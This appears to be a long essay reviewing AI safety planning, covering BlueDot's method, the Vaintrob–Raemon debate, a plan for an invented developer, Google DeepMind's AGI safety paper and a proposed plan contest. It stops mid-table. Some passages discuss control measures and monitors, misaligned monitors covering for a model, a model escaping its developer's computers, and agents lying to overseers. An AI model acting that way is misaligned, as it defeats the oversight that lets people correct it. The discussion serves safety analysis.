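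BlueDot described to its job applicants a method that worked upwards from a list of risks. For each risk, the planners would imagine several ways it could happen, split each story into steps, and look for interventions to block each step. In the notes' bioterrorism example, someone with violent views gets access to a capable AI system, receives detailed guidance from it, obtains the materials, makes a pathogen and releases it, and the disease spreads. A developer could block the guidance by training the system to refuse, and governments could interrupt the attempt to obtain materials by monitoring suspicious purchases. Finally, the planners would pick a small set of interventions that covered all the major risks.

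BlueDot began with a repository of risks compiled at MIT, found it unsuitable, reviewed more than 30 other resources and ended up using an article of its own. The analysis then became too large to manage. BlueDot broke about five major risks into about 25 scenarios and 125 steps, which led to potentially thousands of interventions. Language models could write a passable first draft, but they tended to suggest small fixes for single steps.

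Choosing the small final set of interventions was the hardest part. Some interventions conflict, such as restricting the release of model weights and giving everybody access to AI. Others need different amounts of time or incompatible institutions, and the planners had no clear way to rank them. The result often looked like muddling through again. The method also suited some dangers much better than others. It can deal with bioterrorism one scenario at a time, but no single chain of events describes a gradual loss of control, in which many things go slightly wrong at once, including the systems that are supposed to correct mistakes.

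BlueDot had more success when it worked backwards from a good outcome through five milestones. First it becomes technically possible to control advanced AI, then developers deploy only controlled systems, then their owners refrain from dominating everyone else, then most people keep some real power through the economic change, and finally they live well. The milestones might not come in that order, because a struggle over power could break out while developers were still trying to coordinate. But the planners found that some measures would help at more than one milestone, such as gaining time, training people, building political relationships, and arranging for people to learn from small mistakes instead of catastrophic ones.

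BlueDot Impact advised anyone who tried this to set a deadline and keep to it, because strategy work could go on forever. Every method BlueDot had tried had suffered from that problem.

### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) liked many of the suggestions in Jones's article but strongly disagreed with looking for plans for the whole problem.

Vaintrob began by arguing that researchers have very little idea what AGI will look like, how it might be misaligned, or which parts of checking it will be hard. Some behaviour that worries them today will look silly in retrospect, and they can't yet tell which. They also don't know what theories or guarantees they will have by the time they need them.

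Anyone who writes a full plan now has to fill those gaps with existing concepts. Vaintrob expected this to produce a strong streetlight effect, in which people search only where present knowledge makes searching easy. He thought planners would become too committed to current ideas in a field that was taking in new ones on a timescale of months. He compared the state of knowledge to a map with many blanks, where a planner can only draw routes through the parts already filled in.

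So Vaintrob wanted alignment and interpretability researchers to concentrate on filling gaps in their understanding. He argued that a project can be worth doing before anyone can fully explain how it would save the world. He also wanted people to sketch several ways AI might go and consider how each would fit with governments and industry.

Vaintrob still thought planning was valuable where present understanding is likely to last at least partly, such as on how AI will interact with government, general questions about scaling, and rough models of future development. He also found some safety research too abstract, and advised against spending time on remote areas that are very speculative or need a long chain of backward reasoning.

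These exceptions cover much of what Jones wanted. The three problems in *Alignment is not all you need* concern races between companies, the concentration of power and what happens to people whose labour nobody needs. These problems depend little on how an AI system represents its goals internally. They are about how AI fits with government and industry, where Vaintrob wanted people to think ahead. His objection applies mainly to the alignment part of a complete plan, which has the largest gaps.

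Vaintrob was less persuasive on the psychology of planners. He recalled a childhood fairy tale in which a woman despairs because an axe hanging on the cottage wall might one day fall on a son she does not yet have. He saw the same fear of incomplete control in the AI safety community, along with a perfectionism that treats anything less than a full solution as failure. But whether planners are anxious has no bearing on whether their plans are good. Vaintrob also warned of people like Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's novels who maps out centuries of future history, and said the idealists behind many failed movements had been ready to sacrifice everything for such a vision. He named none of these movements, and the comparison fits Jones poorly, since Jones had read some documents, talked to some researchers and reported that he was disappointed.

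### The puzzle game

Part of Vaintrob's irritation came from an earlier discussion about *Baba Is You*, a computer puzzle game in which the player pushes blocks around. Some blocks are words that spell out the level's rules, so the player can change the rules by pushing those blocks. People normally learn the game by trying things.

*Exercise*, by the LessWrong forum writer Raemon, took that away by asking people to look at a level they had never played and write down a complete plan for solving it before making a move. For each step, they estimated how likely it was to go as expected and wrote down what else might happen. They could include one or two backup plans for steps that might go several ways. Then they carried out the plan. If it failed, they tried again, up to a total of three serious attempts, after which they could play normally. The exercise took two to three hours.

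Raemon wrote that experimenting is normally a better way to solve problems than this, and that a person can think for a long time and then discover within five minutes of contact with reality that they were headed in the wrong direction. But for some important problems, experiments are slow or noisy, or people have to get the answer right the first time. He worried that newcomers to alignment chose interpretability or model testing because those fields at least give feedback, and he wanted to practise thinking for the cases where feedback is poor. He did not know whether the skill would transfer.

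Raemon sat down separately with three junior alignment researchers. When they reached a hard level, each decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70 per cent chance. When it turned out to be false, they found another doubtful assumption and gave it about 70 per cent too. The three made nine such predictions in total, one of them at 60 per cent, and all nine were wrong. If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, that would happen about once in 40,000 times. The attempts were not really independent, and three people is a very small sample, but these three were clearly overconfident.

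A later group that included more experienced people did better. One person solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had put suitably low odds on success. A third gave each of three attempts about even odds. This person had expected surprises but had not thought of the ones that came, and afterwards had some doubt about whether long-term planning works at all.

Raemon concluded that people who can't see a way to succeed start to believe whatever would make success possible. He thought this should frighten theorists, who get little feedback on the hardest parts of alignment. He also thought it should frighten researchers who experiment on current models, because it is unclear whether their results apply to superintelligent systems, and much of what they learn may help build more dangerous ones. He had more hope for researchers who had listed their basic assumptions, asked what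 they would do if those were wrong, and thought about everything that must go right for their work to matter.

Vaintrob drew the opposite lesson. He argued that if clever people can't plan a puzzle in one go, people should avoid having to solve complex problems that way and work to prevent such situations. He was willing to give up on futures in which researchers learn nothing new before the decisive step of building AGI, because solving alignment under those conditions seemed to him basically impossible, at least without superhuman help.

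We can't tell from the game which of them was right. One reader pointed out to Raemon that players know a puzzle has a solution, so a player who has ruled out everything else can reasonably believe the remaining assumption. The players' mistake was thinking they had done so. With AI there is no guarantee that a solution exists, so the same reasoning would be worse. Another reader said that if reasoning about unfamiliar things is this unreliable, people should also distrust confident arguments that AI will end in disaster. That reader thought the obvious remedy was to get more attempts.

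More attempts would help, but somebody has to arrange them. A third reader tied the difficulty to Yudkowsky's worry about first attempts, because a plan for aligning an AI smarter than people may be impossible to check without building that AI. Tests on weaker systems help only as far as the results carry over. To follow Vaintrob's advice, people would have to work out which step can't be repeated, what they could rehearse on a weaker system, and how to persuade companies to stop for the rehearsal. They would do this by reasoning backwards from the dangerous step. BlueDot's planners had done some of this when they worked back from their milestones and recommended that people learn from small mistakes.

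### Raemon's answer

Raemon replied to Vaintrob, agreeing that the plans people use won't be end-to-end and that real solutions are messier than idealists imagine. But he thought there was still something in the idea that "plans are worthless, but planning is essential". This is close to the maxim Anthropic cited in 2023. Dwight Eisenhower used a version of it in a 1957 speech and said he had heard it in the army.

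Raemon proposed that researchers should have a clear story about how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem. He thought most people weren't doing this at all, and that many more should.

His own method divides planning into three stages. He works in OODA loops, a term from fighter pilot training for repeated cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He has a plan for the current cycle, and perhaps for the next if he has a strong guess about how this one will turn out. He then plans the rest of the project as concretely as he can, assuming he learns nothing that greatly changes it. For the period after the project, he pictures as concretely as he can how the results would do some good. He expects to change direction and plans for that, but still expects to be surprised. He thought that without the later stages, people go down paths they could have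 predicted would be wasteful.

His plans also have to work backward from the key problems and forward through near-term goals that give at least tolerable feedback. He tries to show outsiders something fairly regularly.

Raemon's maxim supports his own practice better than it supports BlueDot's project. If planning is useful mainly for what the planner learns, then Jones probably got more out of his 100 hours than anyone gets from reading his list, and a strategist hired to write a plan for the whole field will benefit most from it. On this view, researchers should do some planning of their own. But BlueDot wanted a document that other people could follow, so the plan itself has to be good.

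Vaintrob thought he and Raemon largely agreed. He said he had been annoyed less by Raemon's original post than by other responses, which concluded that alignment researchers should practise backchaining and solving puzzles in one go because nothing mattered more. He accepted that every plan, every game and part of science requires some of this.

Raemon and Vaintrob agreed that nobody can write an accurate plan from the present to a safe outcome, that researchers should expect to change course, and that some backward reasoning is useful. They disagreed about what researchers most lack. Raemon thought it was a habit of asking where their work leads. Vaintrob thought science advances mainly through better ideas and intuitions, and he gave an example from playing chess at school. Beginners insisted on planning in their heads, without touching the pieces, while strong players in friendly games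 moved the pieces freely to show each other what they meant. He suspected that people in Raemon's circle paid too much attention to following long sequences of steps because that skill is easier to explain than good intuition.

Neither man had evidence about which of these holds back alignment research. One could compare research projects with and without a path to impact written down beforehand, and see which led to methods that developers later used. However, more careful researchers might also be more likely to write one down, which would make the results hard to interpret.

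### Fixed plans and plans that change

Vaintrob's argument about commitment works best against a plan that people intend to follow whatever happens, but it is hard to find anyone in this dispute who wanted one. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* recommends that a plan survive the failure of some of its parts, and that planners be able to tell early whether it is working so that they can adjust it. BlueDot also told planners to expect their first attempt to be wrong in important ways. Bensinger had allowed plans to branch, and *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends planning for several paths to success. Vaintrob's own wording also leaves room for a provisional plan, since he wanted researchers to fill in the blanks before anyone settled on a "definitive" course.

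Some of the objection still applies to plans that branch, though. Researchers can write branches only for possibilities they have thought of, and the player who expected surprises still didn't foresee where they would come from. Branches also multiply. BlueDot got from five risks to potentially thousands of interventions while considering only dangers it could already name. Past a certain point, another page of a plan describes just one of many combinations of guesses, and researchers would do better to spend the time on an experiment that resolves one of those guesses.

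Revising a plan may also not undo its effects. BlueDot wanted plans specific enough to leave out some of the people then working in AI safety. This makes sense for an organisation that has to choose what to teach, since a plan in which everyone's current work is essential wouldn't help it choose. But if Vaintrob is right about the blanks, some of the people left out will be doing work that turns out to be necessary. Even if BlueDot corrected the document in an afternoon, someone who had left a line of research because of the plan and spent two years learning another could not easily go back.

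The weight of the objection also depends on how much time is left. Filling in the map first is good advice if there will be time to use it, and Jones was writing for people who thought human-level AI might arrive within a few years. Vaintrob dismissed futures in which researchers learn nothing new before AGI, but he did not discuss those in which they learn a little and then have to decide. Somebody will then have to write a plan while many of the blanks remain.

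### One project, with and without a full story

Vaintrob thought that research on measuring creativity in AI models that generate images, for example, should not need a plan for saving the world. Suppose a researcher wants six months to develop a score for how far a picture departs from everything in the model's training data.

The researcher could justify the project without explaining what effect it would eventually have. Researchers don't understand well how models combine what they have learned into something new, and understanding this matters for predicting how a model will behave in situations its developers did not test. Small image models take little compute to train, and because the researcher can choose the training data, they can check whether the score is right. If the idea is bad, they will probably know within a couple of months. A funder judging the project on these grounds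 would ask whether the question is interesting, the researcher is good and the experiments can give a clear answer.

A full story needs five more steps. The score has to work on image models, and then on language models that act as agents. For those agents, a high score has to indicate that the model can come up with plans its testers did not foresee. A company has to use the score when deciding which models to restrict, and it has to do so before it builds a dangerous one. If each step had an even chance, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole story would come true about 3 per cent of the time.

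A funder who rejected the project because of that figure would be making the mistake Vaintrob warned about. In the story, companies use the score to decide whether to restrict models, because they already use tests that way. The research might instead be useful for something nobody has thought of yet, and the 3 per cent figure doesn't include that possibility.

The story still helps the researcher see that everything after the first step depends on whether the score carries over from pictures to language, which the original proposal would not have tested for six months. The researcher could first spend two weeks trying a crude version on a small language model. If it failed completely, the researcher could look for a different measure, or continue with images knowing that the project was basic research and its connection to dangerous AI was a guess.

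This is roughly Raemon's method applied to one project, with a detailed plan for the next two weeks, a looser one for the six months, and a picture of what might follow. Writing it down would take perhaps an afternoon. The researcher could choose the first experiment without knowing how governments will share out the wealth from AI or which of Jones's routes the world will take.

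## A plan for an imagined company and a plan by Google DeepMind

A researcher who plans a six-month project will usually also carry it out. With a plan for a whole company, the people who can write freely can't carry it out, and those who might carry it out have to consider their employer. Josh Clymer's plan for an imagined company and Google DeepMind's plan for itself, both from early 2025, are examples of these two situations.

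### A company without lawyers

Clymer published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an invented AI developer called Magma, in January 2025, the same month as Hobbhahn's post. *What AI safety plans are there?*, a forum post meant to list every written plan for making AGI go well, includes Clymer's plan, Hobbhahn's plan, and documents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

An outsider has no standing to decide how much risk Google should run, but nobody has to approve a plan for Magma, an invented company, and no real company can complain that the plan misrepresents its intentions. Hobbhahn solved the same problem by imagining a willing company. A writer can have Magma admit that its product might kill people, report a rival to the government, or give up its lead. A real company's lawyers would want to review any such statement first, because regulators and shareholders could quote it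 later.

The drawback of an invented company is that its author decides what staff, computers and internal discipline it has. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described some of what an outsider would have to guess. (Shah was speaking for himself and not for Google.) He said that Gemini, the company's main model, is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once. It has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and speak many languages, and a change meant to improve one of these can damage others in ways nobody predicted. So the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, even though he thinks it cares about safety. Filters that sit outside the model are much easier to change than the model itself.

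Shah told Wiblin that outsiders should think of companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He advised them to lay out exactly what a company needs to do and explain why doing it won't hurt anything else the company wants. Outsiders can lay out the steps, but they often can't give the explanation, because it requires knowing a production process that companies keep secret. A plan for an imaginary developer might call for ten changes to its next model, and nothing in the imagined scenario would show that a real developer could make only three.

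Outsiders can argue about how much danger would justify stopping, or what a company should do if a less careful rival is ahead, without knowing how Gemini works. But their plans are most likely to be wrong about how long things take and which measures interfere with each other.

### What DeepMind assumed

In December 2022, MIRI's Rob Bensinger challenged DeepMind to write down a plan and announce it as its own. Twenty-eight months later, though not necessarily in response, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out what they called Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper is 145 pages long and has 30 authors, including Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

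They were concerned with "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. For most risks, they thought a developer should release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. That approach doesn't work for a harm that must not happen even once, so the developer has to prepare on limited evidence. They compared this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use calculations to rule out that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. For illustration, they imagined an AI at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The word "skilled" raises the bar, because an AI's writing in English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

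Shah and colleagues stated five assumptions behind the approach, including that developers would keep building AI in roughly the present way, with systems that learn from large amounts of data and computing power. They saw no reason for progress to stop at human level, so people would eventually need AI's help to check what AI had done. They were highly uncertain about dates but found it plausible that powerful systems would exist by 2030, so they preferred safety measures that a company could add to its existing methods at short notice. They also thought AI might speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and still faster research.

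Their remaining assumption was "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. This lets the company test its methods on each generation of models and put off work on problems that only much more capable systems would cause. But the assumption still allows fast progress in calendar time. If AI systems do the research, research effort could grow enormously within weeks, and capabilities could grow with it.

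In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan (2025) asked Albanie, who co-wrote the paper, how people could keep up in that case. Suppose the present safety measures will work until research effort doubles, and the staff need two months to develop the next set. They have enough time if doubling takes a year, but Filan imagined milestones arriving every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie answered that the company would have to reassess the risk more and more often, and that AI systems would do much of the safety work. He said the company would have to stop if it could not become confident enough that this was working.

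So in the fastest scenario the company would rely heavily on AI to do safety research, which was OpenAI's main idea in 2022. Shah and colleagues had said their approach differed from OpenAI's because it treated automated research as a way to speed up the work, not as the main goal. Albanie explained that DeepMind had a more varied set of projects and would focus more narrowly on automation if events moved that way.

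Wiblin asked Shah why his team did not prepare more for this. Shah replied that the kind of alignment research he believes in is very similar to ordinary AI research, so an AI that can speed up one should speed up the other, provided the company gives it enough computing power. He thought it more efficient to work on present problems and adapt later, whereas Hobbhahn wanted companies to prepare for the handoff years ahead. Shah's answer is good if safety research is mostly experiments with clear results, but weaker if the hard part is knowing which experiments matter, because AI systems have so far been better at tasks whose results are easy to check.

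Shah was more worried about governance. He doubted that an AI trained to be good at AI research would be equally good at governing, or that governments would be willing to use it if it were. He said he did not know what to do about this and that working on it was one of two things he would consider if he had to change careers.

The blogger Zvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised the company for stating its assumptions but found the one about continuity frightening. He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been fairly sudden jumps, at least to people outside OpenAI. He also pointed out that danger can appear suddenly even when capabilities grow smoothly, if a model becomes capable enough for a new strategy to work. A model slightly too weak to escape its developer's computers may have almost the same test scores as one just strong enough to do it.

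Zvi didn't mind if DeepMind planned mainly for gradual progress, but he also wanted a rough plan for a sudden jump. He described the existing plan as pushing a "big red alarm button". In that case, the company should decide beforehand who may push it and what happens next, because there would be little time and a lot of pressure not to push it. He also noticed a sixth assumption, which Shah and colleagues had stated outside their main list, that dangerous capabilities will first appear in large models built by a few central developers. If people could get those capabilities by combining several ordinary components, restricting access to one component would achieve little, since anyone could rebuild it.

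Bensinger and Hobbhahn had both hoped for this sort of criticism, which was possible only because the company had written down its assumptions. There is less evidence that writing them down changed the company's plans. Filan said most of the paper would be familiar to people in the field, and asked whether the authors had discovered they should be doing anything differently. Albanie said it had been very useful to look for the evidence behind assumptions that had been implicit in the research, and to ask when the team would have to abandon them. He gave continuity as an example of such an assumption, but named no project that the team had started or dropped as a result. The interview took place within days of publication, so it was early to ask. He could not say when work on the document had begun, and nobody seems to have published how many hours it took.

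### Bad users and bad models

Shah and colleagues sorted risks by their source. In "misuse", a person tells the AI to do harm. In "misalignment", the AI knowingly does harm its developer did not intend. "Mistakes" are harms the AI did not foresee, and "structural risks" come from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. Most of the paper is about misuse and misalignment.

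To prevent misuse, the company would first work out how somebody could use a capable model to cause severe harm, and then test whether the model had the abilities to do it. If it did, the company would train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, restrict the most dangerous abilities to approved users, and protect the weights from theft. A "red team" would then try to break these defences. Because a real attacker might work much harder than the red team, the company would give the team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defences work. The authors also wanted to use AI to strengthen society's own defences, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in important software before attackers could use them.

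These defences work best against dangers somebody has already thought of. Filan asked what would happen if an AI discovered a new way to cause mass harm and told its users before the developer noticed. The developer would not yet know which requests to refuse or what to watch for. Albanie agreed that the approach relies on people identifying threats explicitly, and said the company would have to keep looking for new ones.

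The plan for misalignment starts with "amplified oversight". People can't always tell whether a very capable system has given a good answer, so the developer uses AI to help them. For example, it could train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other is trained to expose it, and the judge can mark the answer down. The developer then trains the model on these judgements, looks for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly, and trains on those too.

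The authors expected some failures to get through, so their second line of defence is control, as in Hobbhahn's plan. The company treats its model like an employee who may be working against it, limits what the model can access, and records what it does. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable, expensive one.

Shah and colleagues expected that if anyone ever developed superintelligence, AI systems would by then have replaced human researchers, and each generation would help to align the next. This handoff depends entirely on the first line of defence, alignment. An aligned model would try its best to do good research. Control might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it wouldn't make the model do good research, and people might find it hard to tell that the research was bad. A reader had made a similar complaint about Hobbhahn's plan.

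The authors also acknowledged how little they could prove. They described four kinds of safety case for alignment. The easiest is to argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm, but they expected that this might soon stop being true. Another relies on catching bad behaviour, but the monitors might themselves be misaligned and cover for the model. A third relies on having trained the model properly, but nobody knows how to show that the training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. The most ambitious is to argue that researchers understand the model well enough to certify that it will produce only safe outputs, but they said the field was far from being able to do that.

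Eight months after publication, Shah told Wiblin that the team's thinking about control had developed beyond the paper. It now included giving each AI agent its own identity, separate from that of the employee it worked for and with far fewer permissions. An agent would have to request each further permission and write down why it needed it, which would give the company evidence if the agent turned out to be lying. The plan was only slightly out of date, since the new ideas add detail to it, but someone who read only the paper would have an incomplete picture of what the company was doing.

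### Half of the picture

*What AI safety plans are there?* counts a document as a plan if succeeding at everything in it would be enough for a good outcome. By that definition, Google was the only company with a plan, according to the post.

Shah and colleagues claimed less for their paper, describing it as "a roadmap rather than a solution" and a research agenda with many open problems. They said that technical work was only half of what was needed, and that governance was at least as important. They left out structural risks, which they thought were harder for a developer to address and often needed new norms or institutions. They also left out mistakes, because they thought ordinary engineering practices should make severe ones unlikely. They put off the problems superintelligence would bring, and the possibility that a model's goals might drift as it learns on the job. Zvi suspected that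 they were already wrong to think goal drift was a distant problem. They said little about slower kinds of research, such as agent foundations, but thought somebody should fund them.

The paper says a good deal about training AI systems to be safe and what to do if that fails, but it is not an end-to-end plan and isn't presented as one. An end-to-end plan would have to follow events until the danger is over, which the paper doesn't try to do. It warns that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead, then sets the subject aside. It also says that even if everything in it worked, a bad actor would probably be able to switch to another company's less secure AI.

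Zvi thought it would be fantastic if the company solved both misuse and misalignment, but he thought the world would still be on course to lose. He did not blame Google for the omissions, because a company can identify problems of government without being able to solve them.

Shah gave Wiblin a different reason for stopping short of superintelligence. He said his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and if the team is not ready for what it expects in that time, it might slow down, pause, or go to governments. He thought it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might cause, let alone solved them all. His example was anthropics, the study of how people should reason from the fact that they exist as a particular kind of observer. In some anthropic puzzles, a human and a perfectly aligned AI should reach different conclusions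 from the same evidence, which might affect whether people should let the AI do this reasoning for them. He did not think anyone needed a plan for that yet.

This is close to Vaintrob's objection to complete plans, but Shah was willing to plan further ahead. His team was already thinking about what to do when models' written reasoning stops being useful for monitoring, which he expected to happen in perhaps four or five years. The five-year limit is also risky. If progress is continuous only with respect to research effort, five years' worth of progress could happen in one year, and the team would face the problems it had deferred while still working on the earlier ones.

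The paper is nevertheless much closer to a plan than a safety framework is. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, a review of earlier versions of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, calls them "plans to make plans". In its view, a proper plan would state which tests the company will run and when, what score would trigger which safeguard, and why anyone should believe that the tests and safeguards work. The frameworks did not specify most of this. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes the updated versions as focused more on misuse than on misalignment.

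DeepMind's two documents show the difference. Shah and colleagues described the Frontier Safety Framework as the company's way of putting the misuse half of the approach into practice. Their paper gives the reasons for the framework's thresholds and describes research on problems for which the company does not yet have safeguards.

### What the company's authors could say and do

DeepMind's plan had 30 authors, who knew things that no outsider could. Zvi, who writes about AI for a living, had many objections to the plan but admitted that he could not have produced it in any reasonable amount of time. Even Shah's team can't always predict what else a new safeguard will break, but it is better placed than an outsider to notice when something breaks.

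The paper was also fairly candid. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, praised DeepMind in his newsletter Import AI (2025) for being honest about misalignment. He was puzzled that such worrying statements from the industry did not get more attention, and noted that some people took them for elaborate marketing. Some people in business and government did not welcome the subject. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) contrasted the paper with the Trump administration and the many industry leaders who were determined to beat China to AGI.

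Candour can also harm a company even when it has been careful. Fortune's headline, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025), turned a possibility into a forecast. The authors had said only that they were highly uncertain and found 2030 plausible. A company's press office might reasonably conclude that it should leave the date out next time. A plan for an imagined company like Magma avoids this risk because the press would not report its forecasts.

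The people who write a company's safety plan may not be the ones who decide whether to follow it. When Wiblin asked whether Shah's team could veto the training or release of a model it thought unsafe, Shah said the team's role was advisory. He would take a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training, and she could pass on a recommendation not to release the model. Google's chief executive could overrule that recommendation. Shah did not like the question, because it implied that the safety team and the company were adversaries. He saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

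That may be a healthy way to run a company in normal times, but the paper's approach relies on somebody stopping development if safety work falls behind, which was Albanie's answer to the fastest scenarios. The team that would notice the problem can only recommend a stop. The framework doesn't guarantee one either. AISafety.info reports that under the February 2025 version, development "might" go on hold if the company lacks adequate safeguards, and that the company's adoption of the whole framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules.

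One commenter on Zvi's review suspected that a company would ignore or amend a published safety plan as soon as it conflicted with building more capable AI, and was inclined to treat such documents as "nice-sounding non-binding PR", whatever their writers believed. Hobbhahn had wanted a company's decision-makers to be the first audience for its plan, partly to guard against this. DeepMind's author list includes a founder and senior managers, but signing a research agenda doesn't commit them to halting a product.

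### Promises and flexibility

Zvi thought companies should make strong commitments in advance, including internal ones. Shah disagreed. He told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, a popular idea was to train models on more writing about alignment so they could help with alignment research. By late 2025, opinion had almost reversed. Researchers now worried that a model might learn to act like the dangerous AIs described in such writing, or learn which safeguards to expect. A company that had committed to including the material would have been stuck with a bad idea.

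He also thought that companies get out of commitments when they want to. Anthropic often used the word "commit" in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then weakened much of that language even before the larger rewrite of 2026. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* criticizes DeepMind's first framework for often using "aim" and never using "commit". Shah regarded this as a strength. He argued that Google is so nervous about saying what it will do that people can believe it when it does say something.

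His example is a good argument against promising to use a particular technique, but a weaker one against promising to follow a procedure. Research on training data can't show that a company was wrong to decide in advance who may halt a training run or how quickly the board must be told. Wiblin suggested a procedural promise, to give access to any outside evaluator who meets reasonable conditions. Shah thought such commitments were better but could still backfire, since testing whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons involves dangerous information that many evaluators could not protect as well as Google can. That risk is a reason to write the conditions carefully. Shah still preferred to judge companies on what they are doing now.

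The disagreement matters to who should write a plan because an outsider does not have Shah's reasons for keeping options open. Shah trusts his colleagues and wants them to be free to use their judgement. People outside the company don't know whether to trust them, and Wiblin pressed him on this. An outsider can plan for failures by the company itself, such as its leaders overruling the safety team or keeping quiet about a bad test result, whereas it would be hard for 30 employees to publish a chapter on what to do if the chief executive ignores them.

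Company authorship probably also affects which beliefs get into the plan. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and that ordinary methods will probably be enough. Someone convinced of the opposite might not want to lead a safety team at a company building AGI, and would write a different plan if they did. Shah may still be right, but plans written only by companies will tend to prepare for the milder versions of the problem, so somebody else has to write about the severe ones, including when everyone should stop. Clymer could do that for Magma because it is an imagined company and he had no job there to give up.

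### Critics with a key to the building

Shah's solution was to let companies keep their flexibility and have outside experts check how they use it. He told Wiblin that he favoured independent auditors with reasonable access, who would spend a long time learning the details and then publish a report, probably with parts removed. They would know enough to make careful judgements without sharing employees' biases. Wiblin compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks. The public wants to avoid a financial crisis but can't follow the technicalities, so governments pay experts to stay in constant contact with the banks. Shah said that was almost exactly what he wanted, though he was unsure whether it was politically possible.

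An argument about one of Google's later reports shows how much access matters. Google published a safety report when it released Gemini 3 Pro, and Zvi criticised it for giving too little information. The report gave only relative figures for the model's persuasiveness, so readers could not tell how persuasive it was in absolute terms. It also relied partly on a cybersecurity test without giving the numerical results. Shah said he was confident that the persuasion team, which is separate from his, had not been trying to hide anything. The cybersecurity test was still being developed, and he believed it was good enough to show that the model was below the danger level but not stable enough to publish in detail. Wiblin remarked that a cynic would find this explanation very convenient.

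Shah may well have been right about the test, but Zvi had no way to check, and Shah agreed that publishing a few more scores would not have helped Zvi much. An auditor could have looked at the test questions, the model's answers and how the company graded them.

Outsiders did better with the paper on DeepMind's approach, because they could criticise it without seeing secret results. Zvi could find the sixth assumption and the missing instructions for the alarm button just by reading the paper. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether the company follows the paper, or whether its safety team gets the staff and computers the approach requires. METR's time inside Anthropic in 2026 shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders see the confidential material they would need for such checks.

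AI Lab Watch, a scorecard on which Zach Stein-Perlman grades companies for their work on catastrophic risks, is a version of the same idea that takes less work. Shah admired it and thought Stein-Perlman was spending perhaps half his time on it, reading policy documents and safety reports sentence by sentence. If companies came to accept such a scorecard as fair, they might compete to do well on it. Shah was not sure it was doing much good yet, but running something like it was the other career he would consider.

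In its announcement, Google (2025) called the paper "a starting point" for conversations with the industry. But Wiblin counted it among DeepMind papers that had not received much attention, which surprised him because it described in detail what a leading company intended to do. Shah thought research from London spread less easily by word of mouth than research from the San Francisco Bay Area. People in AI policy also often told him they valued the details in Google's safety reports about how it tests for particular risks. When he asked whether they had read the longer papers on those tests, most had never heard of those papers.

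## The proposed planning contest and the cost in researchers' time

Peter Gebauer's *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* (2025) proposed paying people for plans that would work if AGI arrived within two to four years and nobody made a major safety breakthrough first. Gebauer managed research on technical AI governance at ERA in Cambridge, but the contest was his own project. Hobbhahn had suggested a similar prize in January 2025, and in July Gebauer asked for the money on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects. He offered entrants two documents to build on, DeepMind's paper for the technical side and a MIRI research agenda for governance.

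### What Gebauer wanted

Gebauer left the format open but asked entrants to explain how people would overcome the technical, social and political difficulties of building the first safe "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. Entrants also had to say which major uses of AI would come first and how the world would change. They had to explain how people would get safely through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, or agree to avoid one, and name their plan's biggest uncertainties and weak points.

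This was broader than Hobbhahn's question, and entrants would have found it harder than he did to leave out governments and rival developers. Gebauer would also accept partial plans or improvements to other people's plans, which was sensible because Jones had struggled to find a complete one.

Gebauer's main precedent was the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest, which paid out $275,000 for ideas about how to get an AI system to report what it knows. Entrants raised counterarguments that the hosts had not considered in hundreds of hours of work on the problem, which is good evidence that prizes can bring in new ideas. But the hosts were judging answers to one technical question they knew well, so they could recognise a new idea. A judge with 45 minutes to read a plan for the whole world has to assess claims about neural networks, diplomacy and economics, and will be an expert in one of these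 at most.

A closer precedent is the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy launched in 2023 to find arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 submissions. Gebauer thought some of the resulting analyses were excellent, but an Open Philanthropy employee later cautioned that the winning entries together had not changed the judges' views very much. Even excellent entries may therefore do little to change people's minds, which is a problem for a contest meant to improve what people do.

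Gebauer listed eight ways his contest could fail, with remedies for each. If few people entered, he would offer more small prizes and find more prestigious judges. Senior researchers might be afraid to enter, so he would allow anonymous entries and publish only the finalists' or winners' entries. People might hold back useful work to submit it to the contest, so recently published work could also win. The other dangers were poor entries, badly chosen judges, inconsistent scoring, conflicts of interest and wasting the judges' time. He hoped to avoid wasting the judges' time by screening out weak entries first. He did not list the risk of wasting the entrants' time, or the risk that nobody would act on the winning plan.

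He drew up three budgets, all of which assumed 100 entries.

| Total budget | All prizes | First prize | Reviewing time |
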